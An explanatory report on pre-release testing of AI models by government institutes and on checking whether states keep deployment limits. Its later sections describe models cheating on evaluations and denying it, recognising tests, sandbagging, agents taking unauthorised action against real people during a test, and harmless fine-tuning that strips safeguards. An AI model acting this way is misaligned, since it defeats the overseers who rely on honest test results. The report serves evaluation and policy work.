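# Testing AI models before release and monitoring deployment limits afterwards

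## How does testing a model differ from checking that a limit is kept?

In pre-deployment testing, evaluators examine an advanced AI model for a limited period before its release, looking for dangerous capabilities or weaknesses in its safeguards. Government institutes in several countries do this work. They check, for instance, whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. A deployment limit is a rule on how people may use a model once it exists: where it runs, who has access, which safeguards it must have and how anyone may alter it. Researchers have proposed ways for rival states to check each other's compliance with such limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Such an agreement would have to hold for years, and a few weeks of testing cannot show that the states kept to it.

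### Models and how they change

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions) that training adjusts until the model produces useful outputs. The weights are a computer file that can be copied without affecting the original, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Developers save the weights many times, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Two checkpoints that a company sells under the same name can behave differently. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, as happens each time someone types a question into a chatbot.

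Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data to change its behaviour. A retailer might fine-tune a model to answer customers in the retailer's house style, and someone with bad intentions might fine-tune the same model to comply with dangerous requests. Retraining is further training on a scale large enough to produce a new version with new capabilities. The two differ only in degree, which makes it hard to draft rules that distinguish them.

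Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are refusals that the developer has trained into the weights. Others are filters on inputs and outputs, or checks on who holds an account. These are separate software around the model, so an operator can switch them off without changing the weights. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, so anyone can run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

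### The institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models from the leading companies. Its American counterpart, called CAISI until autumn 2026 and now CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of similar bodies that collaborate on testing methods.

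The British and American institutes test models by voluntary agreement. A developer gives them access to a model, usually shortly before release, and they test it and share the results. The developer can also refuse access, including when an institute wants to examine the model again a year later.

### A property and a course of conduct

A test measures a property of one model under stated conditions. Suppose testers put 200 questions about dangerous pathogens to a particular checkpoint, with the developer's filters switched on, and experts judge that 6 of the answers would be of real help to an attacker. The rate of harmful answers under those conditions is 3 per cent. Another team that repeats the test a year later with the same checkpoint and filters should get about the same figure, whatever the company has done in the meantime, because the figure describes the model rather than the company's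 behaviour.

Compliance depends on a company's conduct over a whole period. The claim that a company served only vetted users throughout 2027 covers every account on every server on every day of that year, including servers the company never disclosed. One unvetted customer in March makes the claim false, even if the company serves only vetted users afterwards. An inspector who finds nothing wrong on ten visits has direct evidence only about those ten days and the buildings the company opened. The inspector may reasonably infer more, but how much depends on how the visits were chosen and what the company could have hidden between them.

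Testing the public product after release is not enough to check that a limit is kept, even if an institute does it every week through an ordinary customer account. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND that has not yet been formally peer reviewed, gives three reasons. First, these tests reveal nothing about large deployments that are not public, such as a disinformation operation or a campaign of cyberattacks. Second, a dishonest operator might recognise the testers from their prompts or network addresses and serve them a better-behaved model, though the paper notes that spotting testers may be hard. Third, a model's behaviour alone does not reveal its history. If a model helps with something it should refuse, the original safeguards may have been weak, or someone may have removed them by fine-tuning,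 and only the second would breach a rule on fine-tuning.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group which holds that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, says in its *Summary* of a 2024 report on verification that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Better science could narrow that gap, but it would not solve the problem of checking developers' conduct. As Baker and colleagues point out, an inspector could have a perfect set of tests and still not know about hidden models that should be tested.

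### An example agreement

The agreement below is invented, and no state has signed it. It serves to make the difference concrete. Two states agree that a named model, which an institute has already tested, may

1. run only in data centres that its owner has declared to the inspectors;
2. serve only users whom the provider has vetted;
3. run only with the safeguards that the institute tested;
4. undergo fine-tuning only in ways that both states have approved;
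5. give way to a retrained version only after a new test of that version.

Two of these clauses involve testing, but testing alone can't show that either is being kept. Under clause 3, the institute can establish how well the safeguards worked in the test, but not whether the operator leaves them switched on. Clause 5 requires a new test for a new version. The main concern is that a version goes into service without one, which the old test can't reveal.

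Examining the model can't show whether clauses 1 and 2 are being kept, because a copy of the weights gives the same answers in a declared building as in an undeclared one, and to a vetted chemist as to an impostor. The other clauses also depend largely on clause 1. Once a copy runs somewhere unknown, its operator can remove the filters, admit anyone and fine-tune it at will, and none of this appears in the records of the declared sites. MIRI similarly argues that a policy that requires monitoring every copy of a deployed model may be feasible if the weights stay secure in a small number of data centres.

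### Declared and undeclared use

Baker and colleagues divide the problem of conduct into two checks. They imagine a "Prover", a company or state that wants to show that it complies, and a "Verifier", who checks whether it does. The Prover first declares which large collections of AI chips it owns and what it does with them. The Verifier must then confirm that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, which together establish that every use complies.

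Each job covers two cases. A declaration may be false, or it may accurately describe something the rules forbid. An undeclared use may run on chips the Verifier knows about or on chips the Prover has kept secret. The table applies these four cases to the example agreement.

| What the inspector must establish | A breach of the example agreement |
|---|---|
| Declared work took place as the owner described it | The owner declares that the tested checkpoint is answering users, while a secretly fine-tuned one does so (clause 4) |
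| Work that the owner described truthfully meets the rules | The owner openly declares a retrained version and hopes that nobody notices the missing test (clause 5) |
| Declared data centres do no undeclared work | Spare chips in a declared building serve customers whom nobody vetted (clause 2) |
| No undeclared data centres exist | A copy of the model runs in a building that the inspectors have never heard of (clause 1) |

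The institutes' current work belongs in the second row, where the inspector has a model and wants to know its properties. The UK institute has gone a little further in a pilot, mentioned by Baker and colleagues, that used security features built into chips to run confidential safety evaluations with the developer Anthropic and the privacy-software group OpenMined. Such features could one day let a state test a rival's model without learning its secrets, although the RAND paper gives reasons to think attackers could hack the current versions.

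A party that wants to cheat will choose the route on which it is least likely to get caught, so the chance of detection for the whole arrangement is roughly the chance on its weakest route. Suppose inspectors would catch the four breaches in the table with probabilities of 80, 90, 60 and 10 per cent (the numbers are made up). A rational cheat would build the hidden data centre, which has the 10 per cent chance, so inspectors would catch about one cheat in ten, even if better tests raised the 90 per cent to 99. The rule is approximate because a party could also spread small violations over several routes. The RAND paper suggests a margin for this, such as checking each route against half the threshold that applies to the whole.

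The scheme covers only large-scale computing, which the paper defines as the amount of work that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. This limit matters a good deal for the example agreement because breaches can be much smaller. Fine-tuning needs a small fraction of the computing used in the original training, and a model that serves a few dozen people needs few machines. Baker and colleagues accept that a frontier model may be dangerous even in small-scale use. They think two of the methods they survey might cover such use: security features inside the chips, and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Power meters and similar sensors would probably miss a small deployment because it could fall within their margin of error. Whistleblowers and staff interviews are a weak defence because so few people would need to know about the deployment.

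Nearly all of this is a proposal. The paper describes many of the technical methods as unbuilt or untested against serious attack, and rates whistleblower programmes as the closest to ready. It does not cover what states should do once they find a violation. The work is divided similarly in nuclear affairs, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

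### Where the diplomacy stands

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is binding on the states that ratify it. Its duties concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it does not limit where a named model may run or when its owner may retrain it. The United States and China began talking in 2026 but have announced no such limits.

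In May, after President Trump's state visit to China, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the first session had just taken place. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met at the White House that week, and each government then published its own account of the outcome. Both accounts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), describe a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel through which each side can contact the other about AI incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", because Trump prefers that term.

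Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report. The US broadcaster VOA (2026), citing Reuters, wrote that the channel was still not operating in mid-November and that the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Even if the channel were working, it would carry only the information each government chose to share.

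US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, though they had not yet agreed to do so, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the exchange takes place, it should improve how models are measured, which is the part of the problem the institutes already work on.

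Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This rule is purely about conduct, so examining a model could not reveal whether an officer approved a strike or merely pressed a button when the software recommended one. The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, noted that Washington had not explained whether approving a whole operation counts as involvement or a commander must confirm each attack.

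The Chinese account was more cautious. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026), and the foreign ministry's statement mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Neither government published a way to check compliance, as Centrum.cz observed and Udinmwen repeated at the end of the month in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

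Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what the guardrails would contain, when they would start or how they would apply. A day earlier he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). The two statements are compatible if the guardrails are bilateral and light, but they give little reason to expect inspectors in data centres soon.

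Researchers outside government have started some of the preparatory work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers that appeared five days after the Shenzhen meeting, examines how to turn general goals into concrete claims that someone could check. "Human involvement" would need to be made concrete in this way. The researchers add that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

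Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to adopt a wider AI safety pact at their summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. He would need both the United States and China to agree, and few people know what form the pact would take.

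## What does a test before release establish?

A pre-deployment test shows how a particular checkpoint scored with particular safeguards, tools and computing budget over a certain number of attempts. Changing any of these conditions can change the score.

### From access to report

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes a procedure AISI calls preregistration. Before anyone connects to the model, staff design the tasks and scoring rules and draft the report, and senior researchers and outside advisers review all three. This helps because a release date may be close, which leaves little time to check the quality of a test once it has begun.

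The access period then lasts days or weeks. AISI planned three tiers of testing. The first tier, automated tests, takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. If these tests suggest the model is more capable than its predecessors in a dangerous field, specialists spend one to two weeks trying to get better performance out of it and looking for new ways past its safeguards. A large jump in capability leads to a third tier of several weeks, in which experts probe the model more deeply and researchers may compare people who use it with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. AISI described the tiers as an ideal it was still working towards, and it did not know how often the automated tests would miss something that the later tiers would find.

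The developer supplies the checkpoint. Since the final version may be ready only shortly before launch, AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model, but it is an open question how similar the two must be. A product name can also cover more than one configuration. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release in April, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model in a setting that uses extra parallel computing. OpenAI generally applied the results for GPT-5.5 to both, and tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could affect the risk.

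A test with the model's safeguards off measures what the model can do, while a test with them on measures what an ordinary user could get from it. AISI wants both, so it asks developers for a "helpful only" version without the trained refusals, control over the filters, and the ability to fine-tune the model. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI a representative launch checkpoint and a second one with reduced refusals on cyber tasks. CAISI's experts worked mainly with the launch version and switched to the second when the first refused. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Under these agreements, developers may also supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier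 AI national security testing*.

A test of safeguards covers only the attacks that the testers try. In OpenAI's biological tests of GPT-5.5, persistent experts could get the model to give answers it should have refused. The full set of safeguards at launch, which included a separate classifier, blocked the serious attacks that the experts had found, but other attacks may exist.

The testers also choose what software and how much computing the model can use. For long tasks, they place it in a scaffold, software that lets the model issue commands, see the results and try again. They usually set the computing budget as a number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Because the model's outputs vary between attempts, testers run each task several times.

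Finally, the institute checks the results and reports to the developer. The checks matter because a model can score low for reasons unrelated to its ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts of test runs and found problems that included refusals and faults in tool use. Small choices of method can also change the results. AISI cited this lesson from earlier exercises when it joined other countries' institutes in a joint test of AI agents in 2025. In 2024, AISI called an evaluation a "snapshot" and considered the science too young for an institute to certify any system as safe.

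### GPT-5.5 and the simulated network attack

One of AISI's hardest tests is a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The model must carry out a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

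GPT-5.5 could use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt. It began with access to the network, so the test did not measure whether it could break in from outside. The network had no active defenders or defensive software. The simulation also did not penalize actions that would set off an alarm in a real company, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes the same simulation. AISI therefore limited its conclusion about GPT-5.5 to small, poorly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

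Other weights or safeguards could have led to a different score. A newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the checkpoint AISI tested first. A launch version with refusals and filters intact might refuse some of the steps, which is why OpenAI supplied the second checkpoint. OpenAI does not state in its summary of AISI's work which of its two checkpoints attempted the simulation, and anyone who wanted to use the result in an agreement would need that information.

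A failure can also be hard to interpret. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed AISI's other simulation, which ends in an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment.

### How much ten attempts can show

The system card that OpenAI published in April reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts at the 32-step simulation. AISI's post in May reports 3 in 10 and does not explain the change. If the figures come from separate sets of attempts, the difference could be due to chance. If a model's true success rate is 20 per cent, about 38 per cent of sets of ten attempts will contain at most one success, and about 32 per cent will contain three or more. With three successes in ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about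 7 to 65 per cent.

The uncertainty matters most when a model fails every time, because that is the result most likely to reassure people. Suppose its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest success rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5 per cent:

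(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For ten attempts, *p* is about 26 per cent, so a model that would succeed in one attempt out of four could plausibly fail all ten. When *n* is large, the formula comes to roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred failures in a row would put the limit at about 3 per cent, and about 300 would lower it to 1 per cent. At 100 million tokens each, 300 attempts could use 30 billion tokens.

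An attacker who can try repeatedly does not need a high success rate. A model that succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts on average has about a 35 per cent chance of failing all ten attempts in a test. An attacker who then ran it 20 times against similar targets would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, provided that the early failures did not alert the defenders.

AISI gets more information from each attempt by counting the steps completed. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished, averaged 16. Counting only successes would have given Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that could not get past the first step.

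Repeating a test cannot make up for a narrow choice of tasks. Three hundred failures on one simulated network would be little evidence of how a model would perform on a network with different weaknesses. AISI's larger collection of short cyber tasks is more varied, but in May it had only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or longer. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5 per cent in at least one of five attempts, with a margin of error of 12.9 points. GPT-5.4 solved 71.4 per cent, with a margin of 19.8 points, so the two ranges overlap. AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall but noted that its lead was within the margin of error.

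### The effect of a larger computing budget

Extra computation can raise a model's score without any change to its weights. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cyber tasks. AISI published a broader study, *More compute, more capability*, in July. Much of the detail is in a technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026).

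The main experiment used six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model attempted every task ten times, five times with feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct and five times without. In each attempt, it could keep working and submit new answers until it reached a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the set. The researchers added earlier data from two cyber tests, one of them The Last Ones, which brought the total to 12 models.

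They recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. An attempt that succeeds after 12 million tokens counts as a failure under a 10-million-token budget and as a success under a 15-million-token one. Averaging over all attempts gives a curve of success rate against token budget, and a conventional test reports only one point on that curve.

The gains varied widely. The table compares each set's usual published budget (the upper end if it is a range) with the larger budget used in the experiment.

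| Set of tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

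The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already large. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget, even though it was small. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and less where feedback is weak.

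Cyber tasks belong in the first group. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's short cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. All ten models tested on these tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. No model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so testers who set a 10-million limit would have reported that none of them could do it.

A cap on tokens also cuts off the longest tasks first, because models need more computing for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. AISI measures this effect with a "time horizon", the human working time of tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is rough. In May the longest task in the collection was 12 hours long, and AISI said then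 that without the 2.5-million cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon.

These results are probably still underestimates, since McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold and did not tailor it to each model. They recommend that evaluators report performance over a range of budgets. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, takes a similar view in a July note. It considers a single score adequate where extra spending hardly changes the result, but says the measure has to account for the gains where they are large. The low end of the curve indicates what an attacker with little money could do, while the high end is relevant to a well-funded state. A test that stops while the curve is still rising gives only a minimum estimate of what such a state could do.

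### Models that recognise tests or cheat in them

A test works best if the model behaves as it would outside the test. Apollo Research, a company that examines models for deceptive behaviour, tested a late checkpoint of GPT-5.5 before release. According to OpenAI, the model wrote that it might be in a test of its conduct, or something similar, in 22.1 per cent of samples. The rates for earlier versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex were 17.3 and 11.7 per cent. These figures cover only what the models wrote, so the models may have recognised other tests without mentioning them.

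A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual or hide an ability. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming when there is a reason to. The model scored 99.6 per cent on one such test despite an incentive to score below 50. But it showed signs of recognising the test in 52 per cent of the samples with the incentive, so this reassuring result is weaker evidence of how it would behave unobserved. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm than earlier models.

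Cheating more often makes a model look too capable than not capable enough. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as breaking the rules or leaving the scope of a task to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model AISI examined in its cyber tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1 per cent. AISI's rates are minimums because its automated monitor can miss cases.

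If a model succeeds at a simulated attack by cheating, AISI may overestimate the danger. It may underestimate the danger if a model cheats on a test where a high score is reassuring, such as a test of whether the model does safety research properly. Asking models whether they cheated is not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often contained nothing about the cheating either, and AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

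AISI staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and AISI believes that no model succeeded by cheating in any of those results. Reading transcripts takes time, which is scarce before a release, and AISI expects its detection methods to become less effective as models improve. It warns that cheating can, in the worst case, invalidate a result, and says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

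### Dangers that come before release

Even an accurate test can come too late. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argues that testing just before release makes sense for products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, and METR describes three ways this could happen.

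A test that takes place after months of internal use cannot prevent harm done during those months. Thieves could steal the model's weights as soon as they exist. If the company stops serving the model to the public, its customers can no longer misuse it, but thieves could still steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them. Employees could misuse a model that nobody outside the company knows about. A model that pursues goals its developers did not intend could sabotage research or try to copy itself elsewhere, either during training or while staff are using it.

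METR therefore recommends that companies forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use at the latest. It also calls for better security, monitoring of internal use and more openness about unreleased models. Earlier tests could help a company judge how well it needs to guard a model, but they would not prevent theft. Theft would also undermine the example agreement, since a copy could already be running outside the declared data centres when the institute began its test.

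A recent incident at AISI shows that a model can do harm without public access. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems through an anonymity network. AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full abilities. These conditions were unlike those of a public release, but evaluators create them on purpose, so the test itself needs strong security.

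### The case for testing once, before release

METR considers pre-deployment tests probably necessary and accepts that they can prevent many harms, including the use of public models for cybercrime.

The first advantage of a single test is depth. An institute can bring together specialists for several weeks, obtain a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and question the engineers who know the model best. It would be difficult to repeat this every month for every model on the market, especially since AISI's experience with token budgets shows that the most informative runs are also the most expensive.

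A single test is also less of a burden on the developer, which has to open its systems only once and for a limited period. This matters a good deal while access is voluntary, and it would matter more between rival states, because each would worry about what the other's inspectors might learn on every visit.

Testing before release lets a developer strengthen its safeguards in response to the findings, or delay the launch. After release, the developer can still correct a model that runs only on its own servers, although some harm may already have occurred. Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, so the test is the last chance for an institute's findings to prevent it. The most important score for that decision is the one measured with the safeguards off, because users can remove them.

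## What can change after release?

After release, company engineers keep replacing one checkpoint with another, customers fine-tune the model for their own work, and attackers look for ways past the filters. Some of these changes would breach the example agreement, while others would be allowed but would still leave the institute with a test result that no longer describes the product.

An old result is still good if repeating the test today should give about the same score. It is void if it describes something no longer in use, and doubtful if the score may have changed and only a new test could show by how much. Which of these applies often depends on whether the institute measured the model's capability with its safeguards off or the safeguards' resistance to attack.

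| Change | Clause it touches | Capability result | Safeguard result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint under the same name | 5 after retraining, 4 after fine-tuning | Void after retraining, doubtful after a small update | Void after retraining, doubtful after a small update |
| Fine-tuning by the provider or a customer | 4 | Doubtful | Void for trained refusals |
| New tools around the same weights | None | Doubtful, because the model may now do more | Doubtful |
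| The operator weakens the safeguards | 3 | Still good | Void |
| Attackers find a new way past the safeguards | None | Still good | Doubtful |
| More people get access | 2, if the provider has not vetted them | Still good | Still good, but more people will attack |
| Someone copies or publishes the weights | 1, and in practice 2 to 4 as well | Still good for the unaltered copy | Void |

### A new checkpoint under the same name

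AISI reported results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The earlier checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in the April 2026 report, and the newer one succeeded in 6 of 10 in the May report. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial simulation that the earlier one had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new product, and that later versions of the same model can change AISI's estimate of what the best systems can do.

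Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to prove an improvement. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if both checkpoints had the same true success rate. For 3 and 6 successes in ten, that probability is about 0.37, far above the customary threshold of 0.05. For Cooling Tower, with 0 and 3 successes, it is about 0.21. Testers who wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30 to 60 per cent would need 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take 4 to 5 billion tokens per checkpoint.

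Broader evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was stronger. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On this index, the newer checkpoint was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The earlier checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, which was two or three months ahead of the trend.

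Epoch AI also says that Anthropic's partners received the stronger version on 7 April and that the earlier version was an internal checkpoint. If that is right, the switch came before the release, and AISI's April result described a weaker model than the one the partners were already using. Some outside commentators publicly argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement to benchmark scores from the early checkpoint.

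Under the example agreement, a breach would depend on whether the company had retrained or fine-tuned the model, and neither the product name nor a higher score shows which. A company would have an incentive to describe a large update as a small one. The drafters could avoid this dispute by naming one exact checkpoint and requiring at least a short test of any other. Many updates would pass easily, since a change to a model's tone probably doesn't affect its hacking ability, but the institute couldn't be sure without running the test.

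### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals even when nobody intends it to. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, on harmless material such as school mathematics problems and computer code. Attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded more often afterwards, and the increase was larger when the training data included some harmful examples.

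Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can greatly weaken its safeguards. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports tests of three models that take speech and other sound as input, using four harmless datasets and two safety benchmarks. Attacks succeeded in fewer than 10 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and in 87.12 per cent in the worst case afterwards. The researchers had selected which harmless recordings to use, so an ordinary customer would probably do less damage by accident, but a dishonest customer could make a similar selection.

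According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which cites several earlier studies, training a model on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken its safety. A provider that screens customers' data for harmful content would not catch these examples, because they contain none.

The cause is less clear. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) mentions two explanations from earlier work. Refusal training may be brittle, so that unrelated training easily disturbs it, or the original model may have resisted refusal training from the start. The paper also describes methods that keep fine-tuning from disturbing the parts of a model most important for safety. These methods could reduce the problem, but a customer with a copy of the weights doesn't have to use them.

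These experiments don't show how badly fine-tuning would affect a leading commercial model. The two text models date from 2023 and are small by present standards. The attack success rate measures how often a model complies, but some of its answers may be useless to an attacker. A provider that runs the fine-tuned model on its own servers can also keep its separate filters in place. The institute's result for the trained refusals no longer applies after fine-tuning, but the complete system may still block most of the attacks the testers tried.

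Clause 4 would therefore be weak if the two states approved fine-tuning by subject, for instance by allowing customer service and forbidding virology. Fine-tuning on a retailer's harmless data would comply with the rule but could still make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A better clause would require the fine-tuned model to pass a short safeguard test before approval. This could be a heavy burden for a provider with thousands of customers who each fine-tune their own version, so the states might limit the requirement to the most capable models.

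Fine-tuning can also restore abilities that a developer tried to prevent. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data, a common precaution for open-weight models in biology. In October 2026 AISI summarised a study of this method in protein models, which learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. AISI called the filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

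In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at AISI, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without data on viruses. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins largely intact. The effect on viral tasks was greater in larger models. On one prediction task, scaling up improved the filtered models on viral proteins only about 36 per cent as much as it improved the unfiltered ones, with a wide confidence interval of 13 to 60 per cent. On other proteins, it improved them 99 per cent as much.

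Fine-tuning then restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than 80 dollars even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They trained each model only once and used a single design, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to other designs. Their tasks measure skill with viral proteins in general, and nobody has yet established how scores on them relate to the danger of a biological weapon.

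Filtering appears to last longer in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained without certain biological texts withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for such an attack would still cost less than 100 dollars if the attacker already had suitable data and knew how to use it.

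*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a separate study of open-weight biological models from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, is less favourable to filtering. It reports that some of the excluded knowledge returned with minimal effort and some had never really been absent. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* presents the same results and concludes that filtering is not enough by itself. If an institute tested a filtered model and found that it lacked knowledge of viruses, the result would be correct for the published file but a poor guide to what users could do with the model a week later.

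### New tools and software

A provider can give a model web access, a better scaffold or more time for each task without changing the model itself. Customers can do much of this themselves with software that runs on their own computers and sends requests to the model. None of it breaches the example agreement, which has no clause on tools.

With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's collection of short cyber tasks. Once AISI lifted the cap, with no change to the weights, the model solved the remaining task on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, but AISI's broader experiments with token budgets also suggest that larger budgets improve performance.

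A finding that a model can't do something dangerous becomes less reliable as the software around the model improves. If an institute found in 2026 that a model could not take over a small network, a better scaffold in 2027 might let it do so. Cheaper computing also makes such a finding less reliable, because an attacker can afford longer attempts for the same money. If the institute had instead found that the model could take over the network, that finding would still be true.

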